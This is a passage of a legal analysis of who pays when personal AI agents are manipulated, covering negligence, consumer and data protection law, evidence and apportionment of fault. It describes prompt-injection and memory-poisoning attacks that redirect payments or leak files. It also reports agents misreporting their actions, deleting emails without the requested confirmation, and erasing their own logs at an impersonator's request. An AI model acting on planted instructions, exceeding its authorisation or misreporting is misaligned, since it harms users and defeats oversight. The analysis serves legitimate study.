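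The user's share of liability will depend on what they knew and what choices the vendor gave them. Granting broad permissions is weak evidence of carelessness if the vendor's set-up screen asked for all of them at once, and stronger evidence if the screen offered a monthly spending limit that the user declined.

A user who turns off confirmations gives the vendor a better argument, since that step was the most likely to catch the new account number. The user could reply that the vendor offered the setting and could have kept confirmations on for new accounts. People also have good reason to turn off confirmations that interrupt every routine purchase.

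How much an ignored alert counts against the user depends on how clear it was and how often such alerts appear. If the agent warned that the landlord's account number had changed and that the new one came from a web page, a jury could place most of the blame on a user who dismissed the warning. Dismissing a vague security notice that appears 40 times a week would count for much less. A user who installs an add-on from an unknown maker despite a clear warning takes a risk that the vendor did not choose, although the vendor may have decided to let any add-on write to the agent's memory.

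In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) notes that a user cannot predict how an agent will behave after a prompt injection, but proposes making it a criminal offence to knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards. A negligence court could similarly distinguish between a user who changes a setting the vendor offers and one who alters the agent's software to remove its spending limit.

The vendor may also argue that the user assumed the risk, meaning they knew of the danger and freely accepted it. Most states now treat this as part of comparative fault, so it reduces the award instead of defeating the claim. The vendor would have to show that the user understood the particular danger, and a general warning about malicious web pages would probably not be enough. States also limit liability for risks inherent in an activity, such as a collision in a football game, but the risk that an agent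 will pay an unknown account without asking the user is not inherent in paying rent.

The user's best reply to all these arguments is that vendors sell agents to people who do not want to supervise every step. Yao observes that agents respond and plan much like a human colleague, so users trust them more and check them less. If a vendor can foresee that its users will stop paying attention, reasonable care includes designing the agent for inattentive users.

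A Florida jury weighed similar arguments in August 2025, in a product liability case over Tesla's Autopilot system. The driver had taken his eyes off the road to look for a dropped phone, and the car killed a woman and seriously injured her boyfriend. Tesla blamed the driver, while the plaintiffs argued that the company had encouraged drivers to trust the system too much. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla, which said it would appeal. The victims were bystanders and were not responsible for the driver's carelessness. If a jury divided the fault the same way between a careless user and an agent vendor, the user would recover a third of the loss in California and nothing in most other states.

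## Consumer protection and data protection law

A user whose carelessness would defeat a negligence claim may still have rights under consumer or data protection law. Cases under these laws concern whether the vendor described its agent truthfully, supplied the service the user was entitled to expect and kept personal data secure. Regulators enforce many of these laws, and users often receive no compensation when a regulator wins.

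### Deception and unfairness in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive and unfair business practices. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce it, so the user in the rent example cannot sue under it.

Under a 1983 FTC policy, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and would affect their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove intent. If a vendor advertises its agent as "safe for payments", it would argue that nobody takes this to mean that every attack will fail. The FTC could reply that buyers would at least expect the agent not to copy a landlord's bank details from a stranger's web page. A specific claim, such as "always asks before paying a new account", would be easier to disprove, because the agent sent the rent to a new account without asking. A warning about prompt injection on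 another page might not help the vendor, since the FTC judges the overall impression an advertisement makes.

Section 5 does not exempt AI products, as Sayyed (2026) pointed out in comments to the FTC that cited several cases over claims about AI performance. In one, the FTC alleged that Workado's tool for detecting AI-written text was right 53% of the time, not 98% as advertised. In another, it accused Evolv of exaggerating what its AI weapon scanners could detect. Evolv's 2024 settlement let some schools cancel their contracts but did not require the company to pay compensation.

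A practice can be unfair even if the vendor made no false claim. The FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. A stolen month's rent is a substantial injury, and the FTC can also count small losses spread over many people. The user had little chance to notice the planted memory, but if the vendor had clearly explained the confirmation setting, the user could have avoided the loss by keeping it on. Weighing the injury against the benefits resembles the negligence test, so the FTC would have a stronger case over a missing confirmation than over missing source labels.

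The FTC has used this test against companies with weak data security. Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's systems three times in 2008 and 2009, taking card details from more than 619,000 customers and causing at least $10.6 million in fraud. Wyndham argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when it is itself the victim of a crime. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court disagreed, because a company can be responsible for foreseeable harm even when someone else's crime is the more direct cause. Wyndham then settled, agreeing to a security programme and 20 years of audits but no payment. The court's reasoning would also apply to an agent vendor that blamed the thief.

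*LabMD v. FTC* (2018) limits what the FTC can order. An employee of LabMD, a medical laboratory, had installed a file-sharing program that exposed the records of about 9,300 people. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a reasonable security programme, but another appeals court threw out the order because it did not identify a specific practice for LabMD to stop. An order to "take reasonable care against prompt injection" could fail for the same reason. An order to stop the agent from paying new accounts without asking would be much more likely to survive in court.

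The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (July 2026) warns companies against steering AI output contrary to consumers' reasonable expectations, even to comply with a state law. In a joint comment, state attorneys general urged the FTC not to adopt the statement, arguing that it wrongly assumes AI output is inherently neutral and reliable (State Attorneys General, 2026).

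The FTC's proposed policy statement could help agent vendors because it distinguishes technological and resource limits from design decisions. It attributes hallucinations, the false statements that AI models produce by mistake, to those limits and concludes that hallucinations alone do not raise Section 5 concerns, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). A vendor could argue that a model's failure to recognise a hidden instruction also comes from such limits, but could not say this of the agent's rules for confirming payments, which are design decisions.

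The CFPB can apply a similar unfairness test to financial products, which might include an agent with its own payment wallet. In December 2024 it sued the operator of the payment network Zelle and three banks over an estimated $870 million in consumer losses. According to Rust's *Statement for the Record* (2026), the complaint alleged that the network had weak fraud controls and gave senders too little information about who would receive their money. An agent that pays without showing the account number could prompt a similar complaint. No court ruled on the theory, because the CFPB dropped the suit for good in March 2025.

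Even a successful FTC case may return no money to users. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the FTC could not obtain refunds through the court procedure it had long used. The FTC can still seek refunds by a slower route, but for an unfair or deceptive practice it must first win an administrative order and then show that a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent. A vendor's failure to include a useful safeguard would probably not meet that standard.

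### State consumer laws

Every state has its own consumer protection statute, and nearly all let consumers sue. Section 5 displaces these laws only if the two conflict, as the think tank TechFreedom (2026) told the FTC. The state laws exist largely to compensate people for lost money, so the economic loss rule is usually less of an obstacle than in product liability. The table shows what a user who lost $2,400 could recover if the claim succeeded.

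| Law | What the user can sue over | Possible award |
|---|---|---|
| California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act | Listed deceptive practices | $2,400, plus punitive damages in serious cases |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Unlawful, unfair or deceptive practices | Fees paid to the vendor, such as $240 |
| New York's General Business Law | Deceptive practices | $2,400, perhaps with up to $1,000 more for wilful conduct |
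| Massachusetts' Chapter 93A | Unfair or deceptive practices | $2,400, or up to $7,200 for knowing violations |
| North Carolina's Chapter 75 | Unfair or deceptive practices | $7,200, because the law triples damages automatically |

Users recover so little under California's second statute because it requires a company to return only what it took from the customer, and the rent went to the thief. Under both California laws, a user who complains of false advertising must also have relied on it. A user who never saw the words "safe for payments" would have a better claim in Massachusetts, where the missing confirmation could itself be the unfair practice. But a vendor's terms may specify California law, and a court would then have to decide whether a user in Boston can still sue under the Massachusetts statute.

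The Consumers Legal Remedies Act covers goods and services, and some courts have held that software is neither. A vendor that calls its agent a service to escape product liability would have trouble arguing that the act doesn't cover it. Customers also cannot waive the act's protections, which gives the user an argument against the liability cap. An arbitration clause may still keep the case out of court.

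Several of these statutes make a losing company pay the consumer's lawyer, so a lawyer might take a $2,400 case. In Massachusetts the user must first send a written demand, and a vendor that makes a reasonable offer within 30 days can limit the award to that offer.

### What European users can demand from a digital service

The EU's 2019 Digital Content Directive gives consumers rights against the company that supplies a digital service, without requiring them to prove carelessness. It also covers most services provided in exchange for personal data, so a user with a free account usually has the same rights as a subscriber.

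The service must have the security that is normal for services of its type and that consumers can reasonably expect. For a subscription, the vendor must supply security updates throughout the contract. The vendor can depart from the normal standard only if it specifically tells the consumer about the departure and the consumer expressly and separately accepts it. A paragraph about prompt injection in the terms of service would not be enough. If the user claims that the agent fell short during the subscription, the vendor generally has to prove that it did not.

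A user with an insecure agent can first demand a fix. If the vendor cannot or will not provide one in a reasonable time, the user can ask for a price cut or, unless the fault is minor, end the contract. The refund covers the period in which the service was substandard. A user paying €20 a month would get back at most €120 for a fault that lasted six months.

The directive does not cover consequential loss, such as the stolen rent, and leaves damages to each country's law. German law, for example, makes the vendor compensate the customer for loss caused by a breach of contract unless the vendor proves that it was not at fault. Because this is a contract claim, the customer can recover pure economic loss, which German tort law generally does not compensate. The directive also excludes financial services, so a vendor could dispute whether it applies to an agent's built-in payment wallet.

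A vendor that falsely advertises its agent as safe also breaches the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which since 2022 has required member states to give harmed consumers access to compensation. The directive is less useful against businesses that plant memories in their customers' agents. Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, lists the lack of a rule protecting agents from manipulation among the most urgent gaps in EU consumer law, since existing rules protect human buyers from tricks that exploit human weaknesses. A shop that planted a preference for its air purifier in a customer's agent could argue that it had misled only software, though a court might still find that it had distorted the customer's decision through the agent. Busch also finds little specific guidance in EU consumer law on how consumers, agent vendors and traders should share the loss from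 a prompt injection.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation proposed on November 11, 2026, would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and add rules for agents. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on it, and the rules would apply 12 months after the final text enters into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

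Article 26 concerns agents that conclude contracts for consumers. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that on first use the consumer would have to choose one of three settings: confirming every contract, confirming only those that meet criteria such as a price limit, or confirming none. The consumer could change the setting at any time and would keep all other consumer rights even with confirmation off. If the vendor earns a commission from the merchant or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation whatever the setting.

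A user who had set a €500 limit would therefore get a chance to stop an agent from buying a €600 air purifier. The duty to disclose commissions would not help if the shop had planted the memory, because the shop would have paid the vendor nothing. Article 26 would not protect the rent either, because the agent was paying under an existing lease rather than concluding a new contract, and because the article excludes financial services.

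Busch had suggested requiring human confirmation above a certain value or for certain products, but Article 26 lets users turn confirmation off. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that the proposal as a whole leaves too much work to users. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether the proposal would protect consumers well in relation to AI agents.

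### British rights and the regulator's position

Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, paid digital content must be of satisfactory quality, fit for its purpose and as described. If it is not, the consumer can ask for a repair or replacement and then for a price cut of up to the full price. If the agent counts as a service, the vendor must use reasonable care and skill in providing it, and the remedies are a price cut or a repeat performance, which would do little for a user who has lost their rent money.

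The act also preserves the right to damages for breach of contract. These can cover a foreseeable loss such as the £1,800 rent, up to the vendor's cap if the cap passes the fairness test. Free users are worse off than in the EU, because the quality standards for digital content generally apply only if the consumer has paid for the content or for something it came with.

The UK's main consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, states in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a business is responsible for its AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. The guidance is for businesses that use agents to deal with customers, and it does not discuss a personal agent that an attacker turns against its user. Its advice not to overstate what the AI can do and to act quickly when it goes wrong still fits the vendor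 of such an agent. A vendor that learned of a working attack on its agent's memory and kept advertising safe payments would have followed neither piece of advice.

Since April 2025, the CMA has been able to fine companies without first going to court. It can also make them compensate consumers. Its work on AI agents has so far been mostly research and guidance, according to Linklaters' *Custobots and consumer law*.

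### Compensation for a leaked tax file in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies that handle personal data to secure it appropriately. Under Article 82, people can claim compensation for financial loss or other damage, such as distress, caused by a violation of the regulation.

The leading case on hacking is *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), which arose after hackers broke into Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency in 2019 and published data about more than six million people. The EU's Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation holding the data must prove its security was adequate. The agency could not escape liability merely because criminals had caused the damage. Fear that someone may misuse the data can also count as damage, if a national court finds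 the fear well founded in the circumstances.

A user whose agent emailed a tax file to a stranger would therefore not have to find the flaw in the agent's memory system. The vendor would have to explain why its safeguards were appropriate, and its attack tests would be the natural evidence. In the rent example, by contrast, the American negligence claimant has to prove that the safeguards were not appropriate.

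The user still has to prove damage. In *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024), an electronics shop gave a customer's paperwork to the wrong person and recovered it within about half an hour, apparently before anyone had read it. The court held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse was not enough. The stranger in the tax file example planted the address to get the file, so the user has much better reason to fear misuse.

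Awards for fear alone are small. Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested in 2024 that about €100 could be appropriate for people who had lost control of data scraped from Facebook. If a thief uses a stolen tax file to claim a refund in the user's name, the user can also seek compensation for the money lost and the cost of putting things right.

Article 82 might even let the user recover the stolen rent, which the new product liability directive probably does not cover. The regulation's definition of a data breach includes unauthorised changes to personal data, and Article 82 has no exclusion for pure economic loss. The user could argue that poor security let a stranger alter the payment details in the agent's memory, and that this led to the theft. The vendor would dispute whether the landlord's account number is the user's personal data. No reported ruling appears to settle that question.

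The UK kept Article 82 after Brexit. In *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), a pensions administrator had posted police officers' annual statements to out-of-date addresses. The Court of Appeal held that the officers did not have to prove that a stranger had opened the envelopes, but that any fear of misuse had to be reasonable.

### California's fixed sums, and whose disclosure it was

The California Consumer Privacy Act lets some victims claim damages without proving a loss. When certain unencrypted data leaks because a larger business did not maintain reasonable security, a consumer can claim between $107 and $799 per incident, or the actual loss if it is higher. Names together with Social Security numbers count, so most tax files qualify. A spouse whose details are in the same file could claim separately. If one attack made 1,000 agents leak their users' tax files, the vendor could owe between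 $107,000 and $799,000 even if nobody had yet misused the data. The act voids contract terms that limit this right, but arbitration clauses can still prevent users from suing as a group.

The user must show "unauthorized access and exfiltration, theft, or disclosure". In an ordinary breach, a hacker enters a company's database. Here the user's own agent, which had permission to use the account, sent the email, and nobody entered the vendor's systems.

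A vendor could find support in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity over the Comet shopping agent. Legal 500 reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals court held, on the evidence so far, that the user who directs the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's systems under a federal computer crime law. The vendor could argue by analogy that the user disclosed the tax file, and that people can disclose their own files to anyone.

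The analogy is weak because the user only gave the agent permission to send the file to an accountant, and a thief supplied the address. Two federal trial courts in California have also allowed claims under the privacy act where no hacking occurred. In *Shah v. Capital One* (2025), bank customers alleged that tracking tools on the bank's website had passed their data to other companies. If a company's own software can make an unauthorised disclosure, an agent that runs on the vendor's servers probably can too. The user would still have to prove that the vendor's security was unreasonable.

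European law leads to a similar result through different rules. In *MediaMarktSaturn*, the shop itself had handed over the documents, and the court treated this as a possible security failure that the shop had to answer for. The regulation's exemption for private individuals does not extend to companies that provide them with the means to process data, which weakens a vendor's possible objection that the user decided what to send and to whom. KPMG's *Agentic AI in retail* reports that the UK's data protection regulator also considers the agent's design important, since access to unnecessary databases and poor monitoring can greatly increase the risk of privacy harm.

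If the user runs a free agent such as OpenClaw on a home computer, the developers hold none of the user's data, so perhaps no company had a duty to secure it.

### Compensation and penalties

| Route | Stolen rent | Leaked tax file | What the authorities can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | Usually nothing | Usually nothing | Order changes, and seek fines mainly when a company breaks an order or rule |
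| US state consumer laws | The loss, sometimes tripled | Any provable loss, or a small fixed sum in some states | Attorneys general can seek penalties |
| Digital Content Directive | Part of the fees; national law decides on the rent | Part of the fees; national law decides on other loss | Ask courts to stop violations |
| UK consumer law | Part of the fees, plus damages for foreseeable loss | Part of the fees, plus any provable loss | Fine up to 10% of worldwide turnover |
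| GDPR | Untested | Financial loss and proven distress | Fine up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California privacy act | Probably nothing without a leak of covered data | $107 to $799, or the actual loss if higher | Seek penalties for other violations |
| Proposed Digital Fairness Act | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Fine up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

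Fines normally go to the state, but the investigation behind them can still help a user, because the regulator pays for it and can demand records that an individual would struggle to obtain. A European user can complain to a data protection authority for free and then cite its findings in a claim for compensation.

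## Proving the cause and dividing the loss

A user who sues without a regulator's findings has to reconstruct the attack. In the rent example, the user must prove that the agent's memory contained a false account number, that the number came from a stranger's web page, that the agent used that number to send the $2,400, and that a better design would have prevented the payment. Each point only has to be more likely than not. The new EU product liability directive lets courts presume some of this, but in an American or British negligence claim the user usually has to prove it all.

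### Where the evidence goes missing

By the time the landlord complains, the agent may have overwritten the false entry or copied it. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, distinguishes persistence, in which the agent retrieves the original entry, from propagation, in which the agent acts on the entry and then writes new memories that repeat the falsehood. For example, after paying the thief once, the agent might save a note that it paid the rent to that account. A month later it could retrieve that note instead of the original entry, and the note would look like a record of the user's own business.

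Asking the agent where it learned the number proves little. According to Dash and colleagues, a model that reads text from several sources together cannot reliably identify which source a passage came from. Agents also misreport their own actions. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent reported that it had deleted a secret that was still recoverable. In another of the paper's case studies, a researcher persuaded an agent to save a link to a shared document and later added harmful instructions to it, so the agent's memory itself contained nothing false. An attacker who used this method could remove the instructions before anyone looked.

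An expert can test whether the agent relied on a memory entry by deleting the entry, running the task again and seeing whether the harm disappears. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) scores each entry by subtracting the harm in the rerun from the harm in the original event. If paying the thief counts as a harm of 1 and paying the landlord as 0, an entry scores 1 when deleting it sends the rent to the landlord. The method combines this score with a check for entries that contradict their neighbours.

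One of their tests resembles the air purifier case. Planted memories led a shopping agent to buy a particular brand of toothbrush in 80 to 83% of trials. After the researchers removed the entries their method ranked as most suspicious, the agent never bought that brand. Reruns alone, without the consistency check, only reduced the rate to between 46 and 48%. The full method failed once poisoned entries made up about a quarter of the memory, because deleting one left others to support the same purchase. A single false account number among hundreds of true entries is an easier case than this. But a court would want to know which entry caused one payment, whereas the study measured whether removing several entries stopped the attack.

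Rerunning the task without a memory entry is a better test of whether the entry caused the loss than reading it. *DriftGuard* (2026) gives an example in which a suspicious-looking memory is harmless and an ordinary-looking one contains a false payment address. Testing every retrieved memory takes one rerun per memory, and each test needs repeating because the agent may behave differently each time. If an expert ran the rent payment 100 times with the entry and 100 times without it, and the agent paid the thief 70 times with it and never without it, that would be strong evidence that the entry caused the loss, unless the vendor had replaced the model since the theft, because the expert would then have tested a different agent.

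The user must also show that the missing safeguard would have prevented the harm. If that safeguard is a confirmation request, the vendor will ask whether this user would have read it. A history of approving every request within a second would weaken the claim, and the vendor probably has a record of it.

### Records that would settle the dispute

| Record | What it would help to prove |
|---|---|
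| Each memory's text, source and time of saving | The false belief existed and came from the web page |
| A copy of the page as the agent read it | The page contained the hidden instruction |
| The memories retrieved for each task | The agent had the false number when it paid |
| Payments, settings and approval requests | What the agent did and whether it asked the user |
| The versions of the model and the vendor's instructions | An expert's rerun tests the same agent |

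Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Agents* that if a log omits a field that a rule depends on, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many events the log contains. For example, a log that recorded every payment but not where the agent got the account numbers would not settle the rent dispute.

Better records need not slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues cite a system that checks each action before the agent carries it out and writes a digitally signed record, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. But *Right to History* (2026) found no persistent, independently verifiable record of actions in the agent frameworks it examined. Signatures can expose later changes to a log but not events that the company never recorded, a limit that *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026)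 states as a formal result.

No general American law requires vendors to keep these records. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that the article does not specify which records would settle a claim. Most personal agents are probably not high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the duties for those systems until at least December 2027. The Cyber Resilience Act's requirement to log changes to data also starts in December 2027. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers log how retrieved information influenced an agent's decisions and let users inspect what it did, but its guidance is voluntary.

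American companies must preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. In federal court, however, a judge can tell jurors to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. Routine deletion after 30 days would not show that intent, so the user should write to the vendor as soon as the landlord complains. Microsoft advises deleting suspicious entries from an agent's memories, but this could destroy the best evidence in the case, so the user should export the memories first.

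### An inbox deleted without an attacker

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, told an OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting on her email. The agent deleted hundreds of messages without asking, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent lost Yue's instruction when it condensed a long session.

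Although nobody attacked the agent in the Casualty Actuarial Society's article, the article describes its audit trail as thin and says it was not straightforward to reconstruct what the agent had done and why. If an agent deletes a user's photo archive and leaves a similar trail, the user may be unable to tell whether someone planted a false belief in the agent or the agent lost an instruction. This uncertainty matters far more in a bank dispute, where the user needs to show that a thief initiated the payment, than in a claim against the vendor, where either failure could come from a defective design.

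### How the law divides $2,400

Once the user has proved the cause, several companies may share the blame. Suppose an add-on reads web pages for the agent and removes the labels that show where text came from. The model follows an instruction hidden in one of the pages, the vendor lets the agent pay new accounts without asking the user, and the user has dismissed a warning. A jury assigns 40% of the fault to the vendor, 20% to the add-on maker, 10% to the model developer, 10% to the user and 20% to the thief. The add-on maker is bankrupt and nobody can find the thief. Suppose the court has also set aside the vendor's liability cap and allowed a claim for purely financial loss.

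Under joint and several liability, the user can collect the whole award from any liable company. Under several liability, each company pays only its own share.

| Rule | User collects | User bears |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $2,160 | $240 |
| Several liability, with a share for the thief | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Several liability, with no share for the thief | $1,500 | $900 |
| Several liability, but the companies also cover the thief's share | $1,680 | $720 |

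In the third row, the other four parties absorb the thief's 20% in proportion to their own shares. The vendor's share rises to 50%, the add-on maker's to 25%, and the developer's and the user's to 12.5% each. The vendor and the developer can pay, so the user collects 62.5% of $2,400.

A company that pays more than its share can bring a contribution claim against the others. If the vendor pays the full $2,160, it can recover $240 from the model developer. It would normally absorb the $960 that the add-on maker and the thief cannot pay, though some states would make the developer cover part of that. The user could also collect everything from the developer, even though it had only 10% of the fault.

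Jurors may well blame the thief for most of the loss. If they assigned the thief 80% and kept the other parties' relative shares the same, the user would collect $2,340 under joint and several liability and only $300 under several liability.

States differ on whether a jury can assign a share of fault to a criminal, and on whether it can do so when the criminal is absent or unidentified. Utah's supreme court has held that the fault a jury divides includes intentional wrongs. The Restatement's volume on apportionment makes those who failed to guard against a particular crime liable for the criminal's share as well, which is the result in the table's last row. That reasoning fits a vendor whose safeguard was supposed to stop this specific kind of theft.

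Washington's supreme court took another approach in *Tegman v. Accident & Medical Investigations* (2003). It held that careless defendants are jointly liable only for damage caused by negligence, and that courts must first separate out the damage caused by intentional wrongdoing. Separating the two is hard with a single stolen payment, because the theft and the missing safeguard together caused the whole loss.

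Some states protect the user when a defendant is bankrupt. A 2020 chart by the law firm White and Williams lists Delaware as a joint and several liability state. It also describes a Connecticut rule for negligence cases, under which the court reallocates an uncollectible share among the other defendants. In the table's third row, that rule would shift the add-on maker's $600 to the vendor and the developer, raising the user's recovery from $1,500 to $2,100.

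California divides the award by type of loss. Under Proposition 51, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1431.2*, defendants in injury and property damage cases pay only their own shares of non-economic damages, such as pain and suffering. They remain jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and repair costs. The user who took the wrong dose could therefore collect the $60,000 in bills and lost wages from a single company, less any share for the user's own fault. Compensation for pain would depend on each company's share and ability to pay.

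In England, each company that is liable for the same damage generally owes the user the full amount, and the companies then settle their shares under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. The law firm Shoosmiths gives an example from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's final statement on AI harms, in which a hospital trust injures a patient with a defective diagnostic tool. The trust cannot avoid liability by blaming the tool's developer, but it could seek a contribution from the developer afterwards.

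### What California's AB 316 leaves open

AB 316 stops defendants in California from blaming an AI system's autonomy, so a jury there could not assign a share of the fault to the agent. The statute preserves evidence of fault only for another "person or entity", and the agent is neither.

The statute barred a defence that defendants had rarely tried. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no defendant who had used it successfully, and cited as an example the Canadian airline that blamed its chatbot. Industry groups objected that the bill might exclude all evidence of how an AI system had behaved. Legislators amended it in September 2025, and the final text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, allows other defences and evidence about causation and foreseeability.

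A vendor could therefore still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model did. That argument is close to the barred defense of blaming the model's autonomy, and courts will have to distinguish the two. The statute also binds people who use AI systems, so a user whose compromised agent injures someone else cannot use the agent's autonomy as a defense either.

### Agents with no vendor behind them

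The user of a self-hosted agent such as OpenClaw may have no vendor to hold liable. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, handed the project to an open-source foundation before joining OpenAI, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society. The foundation's licence disclaims liability, and a non-profit may have little money to pay a judgment. Add-on makers are often no better as defendants, because those who make malicious add-ons are the attackers themselves. By February 2026, a review of OpenClaw's add-on marketplace had found 341 malicious exploits, which had compromised more than 9,000 installations.

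That leaves the model developer. If the jury divided the fault as in the first example and the foundation could not pay the vendor's 40%, the user would collect $2,160 from the developer under joint and several liability, but only $240 under several liability. The developer would argue that it supplied a general model and did not control what the agent stored or when it paid. If the court agreed, the user would collect nothing. A jury might also assign the user a larger share of the fault for installing the agent and choosing its permissions.

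The user of a self-hosted agent at least holds the records. *Agents of Chaos* reports that OpenClaw keeps its long-term memory and daily logs as text files on the machine where it runs. But the agent can edit those files, including its own operating instructions. In one test, a researcher impersonated the owner in a new private chat and got the agent to delete its memory and its records of past conversations. A thief could do the same after the payment, and the user would then need a backup that the agent could not reach.

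### Testing the interaction-based framework

In June 2026 Yao proposed that courts use an agent's log to find the point at which it departed from what the user had authorised. Yao distinguishes three situations:

- In pure tool use, the user controls each step, and ordinary product liability applies.
- In collaborative planning, the user sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, or the agent gives advice and the user acts on it.
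- In autonomous drift, the agent pursues something that the user never asked for.

A court would classify the harmful step by asking four questions about the log. The rent theft has two candidates for that step, and the answers differ:

| Question | Saving the account number | Sending the rent |
|---|---|---|
| Did the user set a goal? | Yes, a summary of the page | Yes, paying the landlord |
| Does a chain of steps connect the goal to the harmful step? | No | Yes |
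| Was the step within the agent's permissions? | Probably | Yes |
| Was it a high-risk step without confirmation? | Arguably | Yes |
| Result | Autonomous drift | Collaborative planning |

Yao treats the payment by analogy to the law of independent contractors, whose clients specify a result and are generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Because the user chose the goal and the agent chose the account, responsibility would fall mainly on the company that let the agent make payments without limits or confirmation. A user who had knowingly given the agent unrestricted authority to pay would share the fault.

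For the saved account number, Yao would apply the rule for a frolic, when an employee abandons the job to pursue something else. The user would bear no responsibility for the agent's conduct, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design. The user would not have to prove carelessness, but strict product liability usually does not cover stolen money. The user would therefore do better to focus on the payment and sue for negligence.

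The wrong dose is an example of the other kind of collaborative planning, in which the agent advises and the user acts. Yao would hold the developer responsible if the agent presented the dose with false certainty and no source. If the agent instead showed that the dose came from an unverified web page and recommended checking it, the user would bear part of the loss.

None of Yao's four worked cases involves an attacker who plants a belief in the agent, and the framework does not specify how much of the blame the attacker should take. The log could also be misleading. If the planted text came from one of the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft studied, a court searching the log for the user's goal would find one the user never wrote.

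Yao accepts that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions. Yao also accepts that the company most likely to be sued often controls the log, and would therefore treat missing or selective logs as evidence of a defective design and let courts shift the burden of proof to whoever controlled the logging. This would help the rent victim far more than the federal rule on lost records, because the victim would not have to show that the vendor meant to destroy anything. With a self-hosted agent, though, the user may control the logging.

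## How liability rules change what vendors spend on security

Missing logs, liability caps and the cost of lawyers all reduce what a vendor can expect to pay when attackers rob its users, which gives the vendor less reason to prevent the thefts. Economists compare legal rules by asking how people would act under each rule before an accident happens, then adding up what everyone would spend on precautions and lose in accidents.

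### A vendor with a million users

In a hypothetical example, a vendor supplies a personal agent to 1 million users. Each year attackers compromise 20,000 agents and each victim loses $1,000, so losses total $20 million. For $5 million a year, the vendor could run a defence that prevents 75% of the losses, for example by labelling memories by source and restricting those from strangers. Users could also confirm every payment, which would take time worth $4 to each user, or $4 million in total, and would halve whatever losses remained.

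| Precautions | Cost of the defence | Users' time | Remaining losses | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $20 million | $20 million |
| Confirmations only | $0 | $4 million | $10 million | $14 million |
| Defence only | $5 million | $0 | $5 million | $10 million |
| Both | $5 million | $4 million | $2.5 million | $11.5 million |

The defence alone is the cheapest choice. Once the vendor has it, confirmations would cost users $4 million in time and save only $2.5 million. The vendor is therefore the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. The idea comes from the Yale law professor Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that, apart from doing justice, accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them.

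If the agent asked users to confirm only payments to new accounts, confirmations might cost them $1 million instead of $4 million. If confirmations still halved the remaining losses, using both precautions would cost $8.5 million and become the best choice. The vendor decides when the agent asks, so it also controls much of the cost of the users' precaution. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed placing liability on whoever can best compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and act on the comparison. A vendor can count attacks across a million agents and test defences against them, while a user sees only one agent.

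### What the vendor does under each rule

The next table assumes that users know the risk, that every victim with a valid claim collects at no cost, and that courts make no mistakes. Users' costs include their uncompensated losses and their time.

| Rule | Precaution chosen | Vendor's cost | Users' cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Confirmations | $0 | $14 million | $14 million |
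| Liability capped at $100 per victim | Confirmations | $1 million | $13 million | $14 million |
| Negligence | Defence | $5 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| Strict liability | Defence | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |
| Strict liability, less 25% for users who did not confirm | Defence | $8.75 million | $1.25 million | $10 million |

Without liability, the vendor would save nothing by spending $5 million on security, so users protect themselves by confirming payments. This takes $4 of each user's time and prevents an average of $10 in losses. If users do not realise they are at risk, they will not confirm payments, and the total cost rises to $20 million.

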